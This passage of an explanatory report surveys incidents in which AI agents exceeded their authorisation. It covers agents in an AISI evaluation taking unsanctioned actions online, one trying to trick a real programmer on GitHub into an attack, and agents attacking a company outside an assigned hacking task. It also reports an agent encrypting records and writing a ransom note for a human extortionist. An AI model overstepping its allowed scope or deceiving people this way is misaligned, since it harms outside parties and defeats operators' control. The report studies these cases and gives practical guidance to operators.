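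In AISI's own incident, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created an account on the software site GitHub and tried to trick a real programmer into helping with an attack through the programmer's own project. Willison quotes AISI's statement that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. AISI was unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

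Anthropic's incidents began with a similar confusion. In its evaluation, Claude was told that it had no internet access when it was connected to the live internet, and a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic at first described the three cases it knew of as closer to an operational failure. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that the company later also blamed motivated reasoning and the model's willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

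JadePuffer is the only case in the table with a ransom demand. An AI agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and left a ransom note it had written, with a Bitcoin address. It did so on behalf of a human extortionist. Сизов (2026), in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, relays a correction from Sysdig, the security company that found the case: a person had set up and directed the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. Early coverage had described an operation without human oversight. In a case reported that November, human hackers likewise used an AI agent to set a ransom for an Israeli company and advise on the negotiation, according to Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026).

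None of these cases involved an AI that took control of a power or water system. Attackers did disrupt water utilities in at least seven US states in 2026 and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

Researchers disagree on how much the incidents reveal about AI systems' own motives. In Scientific American, a researcher named Mitchell argues that the systems hacked when people asked them to, and that people who deliberately equip agents to cause harm are the greater danger. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers repeatedly chose methods their operators had not authorised. Both descriptions fit the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI set a hacking task and the agents attacked a company outside that task.

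For an operator who receives a demand today, the record supports Mitchell's emphasis. A message from a self-described AI is more likely to come from a hoaxer or a criminal using AI tools than from an AI acting for itself, because only people are known to have made such demands outside a test. That estimate could change quickly, and it doesn't help the operator judge whether the sender has access. If a breaker has opened at the time given in the message, the operator needs to investigate and isolate the affected system, whoever sent the message.
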